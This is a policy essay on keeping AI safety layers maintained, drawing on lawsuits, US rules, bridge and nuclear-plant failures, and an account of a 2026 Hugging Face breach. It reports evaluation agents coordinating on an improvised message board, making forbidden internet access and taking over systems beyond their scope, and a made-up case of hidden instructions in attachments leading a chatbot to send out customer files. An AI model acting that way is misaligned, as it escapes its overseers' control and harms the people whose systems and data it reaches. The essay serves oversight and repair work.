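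A public statement can also become false without anyone changing it. An operator might truthfully say on its website that it retests its filters every month, then leave the statement up after the engineer who ran the tests has left and the tests have stopped. The operator's inventory should therefore list each public claim about a safety layer, with an owner who confirms or withdraws it after every test.

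SB 53 applies this approach directly to frontier developers by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A court could find it unreasonable for an operator to claim that its filter works without testing it, even if the operator sincerely believes the claim, so the rule gives operators some reason to test before making such claims.

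The main weakness of deception law is that it applies only to what operators claim, so an operator can reduce its legal risk by saying less about its upkeep, which is cheaper than improving it. Laws that require publication counter this. If SB 53 required developers to publish the share of new attacks their safety systems catch each quarter, they could no longer stay silent, and falsifying the figure would be illegal.

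### Why suits follow visible harm

Other suits against OpenAI also followed publicly visible events. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing ChatGPT's risks, suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing the product to children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

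In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The company responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

A case in Canada concerns human review more directly. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, people who said they were harmed filed more than 30 suits. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the shooting a tragedy and said the company had strengthened its safeguards. The province has yet to prove its claim, but the case raises a standard question about upkeep, which is whether anyone acts on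 what a safety layer detects.

Attorneys general have good reasons to wait for visible harm. They have limited staff and many industries to cover, and a serious incident gives them witnesses, documents, public support and grounds for a subpoena. A filter that has slowly decayed provides none of these until somebody exploits it.

When enforcement begins only after harm, which negligent operators end up in court depends on luck. Suppose 20 operators neglect their monitors and each has a 5 percent chance of a public incident in a year. On average, one of them will face an investigation that year, while the other 19 save the money they would have spent on maintenance. The one investigated may fairly complain of being singled out, even if it deserves a penalty. Random inspections would spread the risk of a penalty across all 20 and could catch the neglect before anyone was hurt.

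### What US agencies must do with their own systems

The federal government has more direct power over its own AI systems than over private ones. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal system that decides which benefit claims to stop would normally qualify.

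Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring its performance and harmful effects, train the people who use it, and maintain human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have a way to seek a review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. If a system does not comply, the agency is supposed to stop using it.

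On paper, this is a stronger maintenance duty than SB 53's because it requires monitoring whether or not the agency promised any. But agencies largely enforce it themselves. Each agency decides whether its own system is high-impact, and officials can argue that a system doesn't qualify because its output was only one factor in a decision. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

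Some waivers are sensible. For example, switching off a system that detects faults in air traffic equipment could be more dangerous than using it while staff finish an assessment. The memorandum requires agencies to track waivers, report them to OMB and publish summaries. The summaries are useful to outsiders, but they don't show whether an agency with no waivers complied fully or classified its riskiest systems as low-impact. An inspector would need to examine a sample of the systems left off the agency's high-impact list to find out.

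The memorandum provides for no fines, and a fine would only move money between parts of the government. Stopping a non-compliant system is a more serious threat, but the agency's managers would be reluctant to carry it out if they had already cut the staff who used to do its work. The memorandum does not cover state and city bodies, so the housing office would need similar rules from its own government.

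### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried to supervise private AI systems through disclosure and complaints. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The annual audit resembles a duty to maintain the system, since an employer can't keep relying on the test it ran before buying the tool.

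In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the department's work. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly two years. When auditors made test calls about automated hiring to 311, the city's information line, 75 percent of the calls did not reach the department.

The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The sample is too small to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, but the difference suggests that the department's reviewers missed many potential violations that were visible from outside.

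Two complaints are almost no evidence of how well employers complied, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened their applications and may not know that the law required an audit. If one affected applicant in 100 suspected a violation, one in ten of those called the city, and a quarter of the calls reached the right office, the department would hear from one affected applicant in 4,000.

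Employers also decide whether the law covers their tools. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement in a hiring decision, so an employer can conclude that its software merely advises the recruiter and publish nothing. Someone visiting the employer's website then can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no covered tool. A public register of tools, including those that employers considered exempt, would let inspectors choose companies to check at random.

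Complaints would work even less well for a malware filter, because its victims rarely know which operator to complain about.

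## Turning a finding into a repair

An operator can know that a safety layer has decayed and still not repair it. Assessors and regulators can find a fault, but usually only the operator can fix it, and that takes money, staff and sometimes a pause in service. Official investigations of a bridge in Pittsburgh and a nuclear plant in Ohio describe step by step how organisations put off repairs.

### The Fern Hollow Bridge

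On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park, carrying a bus and four cars. Two people suffered serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the collapse to a corroded plate in one of the bridge's four steel legs. Its report, *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), describes what inspectors had found over the previous 16 years.

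The city owned the bridge and was responsible for repairing it. Contractors for the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) inspected it on the city's behalf.

- **2005:** Inspectors recorded a hole of two by four inches in the southwest leg, the one that later failed.
- **2007:** They recommended reinforcing parts of the legs that had rusted through. They gave the job priority 2 on a scale from 0 (critical) to 5 (routine), which meant the city should do it within 24 months.
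- **2009:** The city replaced the drainpipes but postponed a rust-inhibiting coating for the legs, citing the weather. Investigators found no sign that anyone ever applied it.
- **2013:** The hole was now 11 inches square. Inspectors asked for an urgent analysis of the bridge's stability, which led to a weight limit of 26 tons.
- **2018:** A resident posted a photograph of a rusted-through brace on Twitter. By the resident's account, the brace was gone within a couple of weeks.
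- **2021:** Inspectors again recommended repairing the legs, still at priority 2. The two-year deadline had by then run out seven times.

The city did act on the items that inspectors marked 0 or 1, which included warning signs, a corroded light pole and the loose brace. PennDOT's tracking system produced reports only on items with those two grades. PennDOT's assistant chief bridge engineer told investigators that lower-priority items "fall off of any type of report", so the agency had no routine reminder that the legs were overdue.

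The inspectors failed to clean the rust off the bridge before measuring, and they rated it "poor" when its condition justified "serious" or "critical". But NTSB thought more accurate measurements were unlikely to have changed the city's response, because the city already had reports that described the damage and prescribed the repairs. In its statement of probable cause, NTSB blamed the city's failure to act on the repeated recommendations in those reports.

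The 26-ton weight limit made the bridge seem safer than it was. Engineers had made errors in calculating it, and a computer model built after the collapse showed that the corroded bridge could no longer carry that weight. The bus weighed about 22 tons, so its driver was obeying the limit.

By delaying, Pittsburgh avoided paying for steel plates, a coating and regular drain cleaning, and it had neither staff nor a schedule for the cleaning. Nobody seems to have weighed those savings against the risk. From 2018 to 2021, the city spent only about $300,000 a year on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges. According to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *NTSB cites Pittsburgh, state, federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024), a city official accepted the findings and said that poor records and personnel problems made it hard to determine why the work was not done.

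### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the dispute was over when to shut down the reactor and look for damage. In spring 2001, inspections at a South Carolina plant revealed large cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

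At first, NRC staff wrote in a memo that FirstEnergy had not justified the delay and that they intended to order a shutdown by 31 December. They never issued the order, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown in mid-February.

In early March, FirstEnergy discovered that acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

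FirstEnergy and the NRC's inspectors had both seen signs of a leak for years. Boric acid from the cooling water clogged the building's air coolers so often that staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. FirstEnergy made this cleaning a routine task. The leak rate stayed at more than twice its old level even after a repair, but it was below the NRC's limit, so inspectors did not pursue it.

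A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust and acid on the lid. The inspector did not recall them, but said he would have assumed the company would deal with the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but GAO found that it had not finished.

The delay let FirstEnergy combine the inspection with refuelling instead of stopping the reactor twice. A 42-day refuelling stop in 2000 had cost it about $23m in replacement power, or roughly $0.55m a day. After the discovery, the plant stayed shut for two years at a cost of about $640m. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* puts the agency's fine at more than $5m, which was small by comparison.

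Most of the $640m probably resulted from earlier neglect, since the NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. According to the NRC, an analysis that FirstEnergy later commissioned for a dispute with its insurer concluded that the hole could have formed in a few weeks. FirstEnergy had a financial interest in that dispute, but if the analysis was right, the six-week delay mattered more, because a December inspection might have found the cracks before the hole formed.

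People also disagree about why the NRC gave way. Its Inspector General blamed the delay largely on staff concern about FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR, a trade magazine. In a passage quoted in the NRC's reply (NRC, 2003), the Inspector General noted that considering such costs fitted the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on operators.

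GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. The NRC had no rules for deciding when to shut down a plant and did not explain its decision for more than a year. Its risk estimate was too low but still exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. An AI regulator that may have to suspend a service should decide in advance what evidence would justify delaying the suspension, because it will be under pressure once an operator works out what the suspension would cost.

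### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could attack computers. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The breach is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT's filters failed. But operators of public services also receive alerts and have to decide whether to stop something, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how its staff made such decisions.

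| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of the messages was still not apparent to incident-response leaders in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
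| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach, which took place on 11–13 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

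OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders knew about the improvised message board and which evaluation was involved.

The on-call staff may have thought that attacks were normal in a test of hacking ability. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI published almost nothing about its employees' reasoning, an omission criticized in the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. A regulator might not have received a report either, because Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*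 points out.

OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning and actions, but it has given two different accounts of what the system covered. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and major reinforcement-learning runs. In the technical report, published eight days later, it said monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work. By either account, coverage had gaps, and OpenAI's claim about what its new system would have caught implies that nothing equivalent covered this evaluation.

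OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever its Astra model uses tools. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

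The 30-minute rule described earlier may be the most useful change. In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default after the most serious alerts.

OpenAI's claim that the expanded system works rests on the two results described earlier, which Business Today reported. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach. In September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes.

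These claims concern detection and the start of a review. The replay can't show whether staff would have stopped the agents, and the alert on 27 June didn't prevent the breach even though it came much more than 30 hours beforehand. The September figure doesn't include the time it took to end the danger. An assessor should ask for the time from each alert to an effective stop.

### What makes an operator accept a costly stop

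OpenAI stopped work several times after the breach, despite the expense. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused training again in September. That month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

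Several things had changed since 27 June. There was a known victim, the agents had also got deep into OpenAI's own systems, and state authorities were investigating, including California's, which later sued. Any of these could explain why the company became more willing to stop. The GPT-6.1 decision reportedly followed a bad internal test, which makes it the best sign that test results alone can stop a release. But it came during intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when fewer people are watching.

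The length of a stop also matters. Suppose a serious incident does $400m of harm, and the chatbot's operator expects to pay $25m of that on average, as in the earlier example. Suspending the chatbot's ability to run code costs $10,000 an hour in lost business. The operator gains from stopping if the chance that the stop prevents an incident is greater than the total cost of the stop divided by $25m.

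| Length of stop | Cost | Chance at which it pays the operator | Chance at which it pays society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $5,000 | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| One day | $240,000 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Two weeks | $3.36m | 13% | 0.8% |

A half-hour stop is so cheap that the person on shift should be able to order it without asking anyone. When a stop would take two weeks and the risk is between about 0.8 and 13 percent, the operator would keep going even though society would be better off if it stopped. An outside authority is most useful in that range.

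Operators can also make stops cheaper by designing the service so they can switch off one function at a time. FirstEnergy had to shut down a whole reactor to inspect its lid, but a chatbot can keep answering questions while its code tool is off.

### Whether attention lasts

Pittsburgh spent more on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges in the year from August 2022 ($1.267m) than in the four years from 2018 to 2021 combined ($1.199m). It also hired engineers and closed another deteriorating bridge. The spending figures end in July 2023, 18 months after the collapse, so they don't show whether the city will keep spending once people forget it. Since voters tend to reward relief more than prevention, city officials will have some reason to cut back.

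By May 2004, more than two years after the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC had carried out less than half of its planned improvements, GAO found. FirstEnergy had replaced the damaged lid with one from a mothballed plant in Michigan. In 2010, an inspection required by the NRC found cracks in that lid too, according to the NRC's account. The Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010) reports that the agency judged that FirstEnergy had acted responsibly after the cracks were found but probably should have examined the lid more closely before buying it.

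The 2010 inspection suggests that a fixed duty can remain effective after public attention has faded. The NTSB's recommendations after Fern Hollow could have a similar effect. Zenkevich (2024) reported for the radio station WESA that the NTSB asked PennDOT to track recommended repairs until they are complete.

It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's attention will last. The company responded quickly in September, but that was only two months after the breach, when everyone on call had good reason to be watchful. A better test would be to plant an alert on a holiday weekend two years from now and see how long staff take to respond.

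### A procedure for repairs

An operator can reduce these failures by agreeing on a repair procedure before it finds the next fault. The steps below apply to any safety layer.

| Step | What the operator does | Signs that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity grade | Grades the fault by the harm it could cause, and regrades it if it gets worse | The fault grows but keeps the same grade |
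| Named owner | Makes one person responsible for the repair | Each team thinks another is handling it, or the owner has left |
| Deadline | Sets a date that only someone senior to the owner can extend, in writing | Dates pass or move without explanation |
| Interim restriction | Limits the service until the repair is complete, and tests the limit | A temporary measure has no end date, or nobody has checked that it works |
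| Authority to stop the system | Lets the person on shift halt the activity without permission | Staff discuss an alert while the activity continues |
| Protected budget | Sets aside repair money that other teams can't spend | Repairs wait for next year's budget |
| Independent retest | Has someone outside the repair team test the result on new cases | Records say the work is complete but contain no test result |
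| Publication of overdue items | Lists every late repair with its grade and age | The list leaves out lower grades, or is empty because testing has stopped |

The deadline and the level of oversight depend on the grade, so it needs particular care. One simple rule would be to raise the grade by one step each time a deadline passes without a repair. Under this rule, the repair of the Fern Hollow Bridge's legs would have reached priority 1 in 2009 and appeared in PennDOT's reports 12 years before the collapse. Operators might respond by giving faults low initial grades, so an assessor should regrade a sample.

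Another sign of neglect is a workaround that has become routine, such as FirstEnergy's repeated cleaning of the air coolers. An AI operator might have a monitor that produces the same alert every night until the reviewers mute it. The alert may be false, but someone should check before they mute it and, if it is false, fix the monitor.

A customer that rents a model can't repair the developer's filters, but the housing office can still follow most of the procedure. It can name someone to press the developer for a repair, limit what the assistant can do in the meantime, and authorise its own staff to switch the assistant off.

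### One finding from alert to closure

This invented example follows a single fault in the general-purpose chatbot. At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, the monitor flags a session in which the chatbot has sent a customer's file to an address the customer never mentioned. The reviewer on shift opens the alert at 2:22. By 2:40 she still can't tell whether it is a false alarm, so she blocks the code tool from connecting to outside addresses. She doesn't need permission, and the rest of the service stays up. A colleague immediately checks the block by trying to send out a test file, and the transfer fails.

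By nine o'clock, engineers have found the cause. A software update the previous Thursday stopped the chatbot's screening system from reading some kinds of attachment, so hidden instructions in those files reached the model. The engineers test the system by planting instructions in 40 attachments, and it catches 18, or 45 percent. Before the update, it caught about 95 percent.

The safety manager gives the fault the second-highest grade, which carries a seven-day deadline, and names the head of tool screening as its owner. The repair needs two engineers and $60,000 from the protected budget. Another team searches the records from Thursday onward, finds three more customers whose files left the system, and notifies them.

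On Friday, the owner reports that the repaired screen catches 39 of the 40 attachments. But the engineers had used those same attachments while fixing the fault. On Monday, testers who don't report to the owner try 200 new ones. The pass mark is 180, which a screen that still caught 95 percent would almost always reach. The screen catches only 171, because it still can't read text inside images.

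The restriction costs about $20,000 a day, and the product team asks to lift it because most of the fault is fixed. The safety manager refuses, since only a passed retest can end the restriction. When the deadline passes on Tuesday, the repair goes on the published list of overdue items, without details that would help an attacker, and the owner has to explain the delay to the chief executive.

The engineers finish the second repair on Thursday morning. The testers run the screen on another 200 new attachments and it catches 191, so the safety manager lifts the restriction that afternoon. She records the repair as two days late and updates the list of events that require a retest to include any change to the attachment software. She keeps the finding open for another month, until the testers send a fresh set of attachments and the screen passes again.
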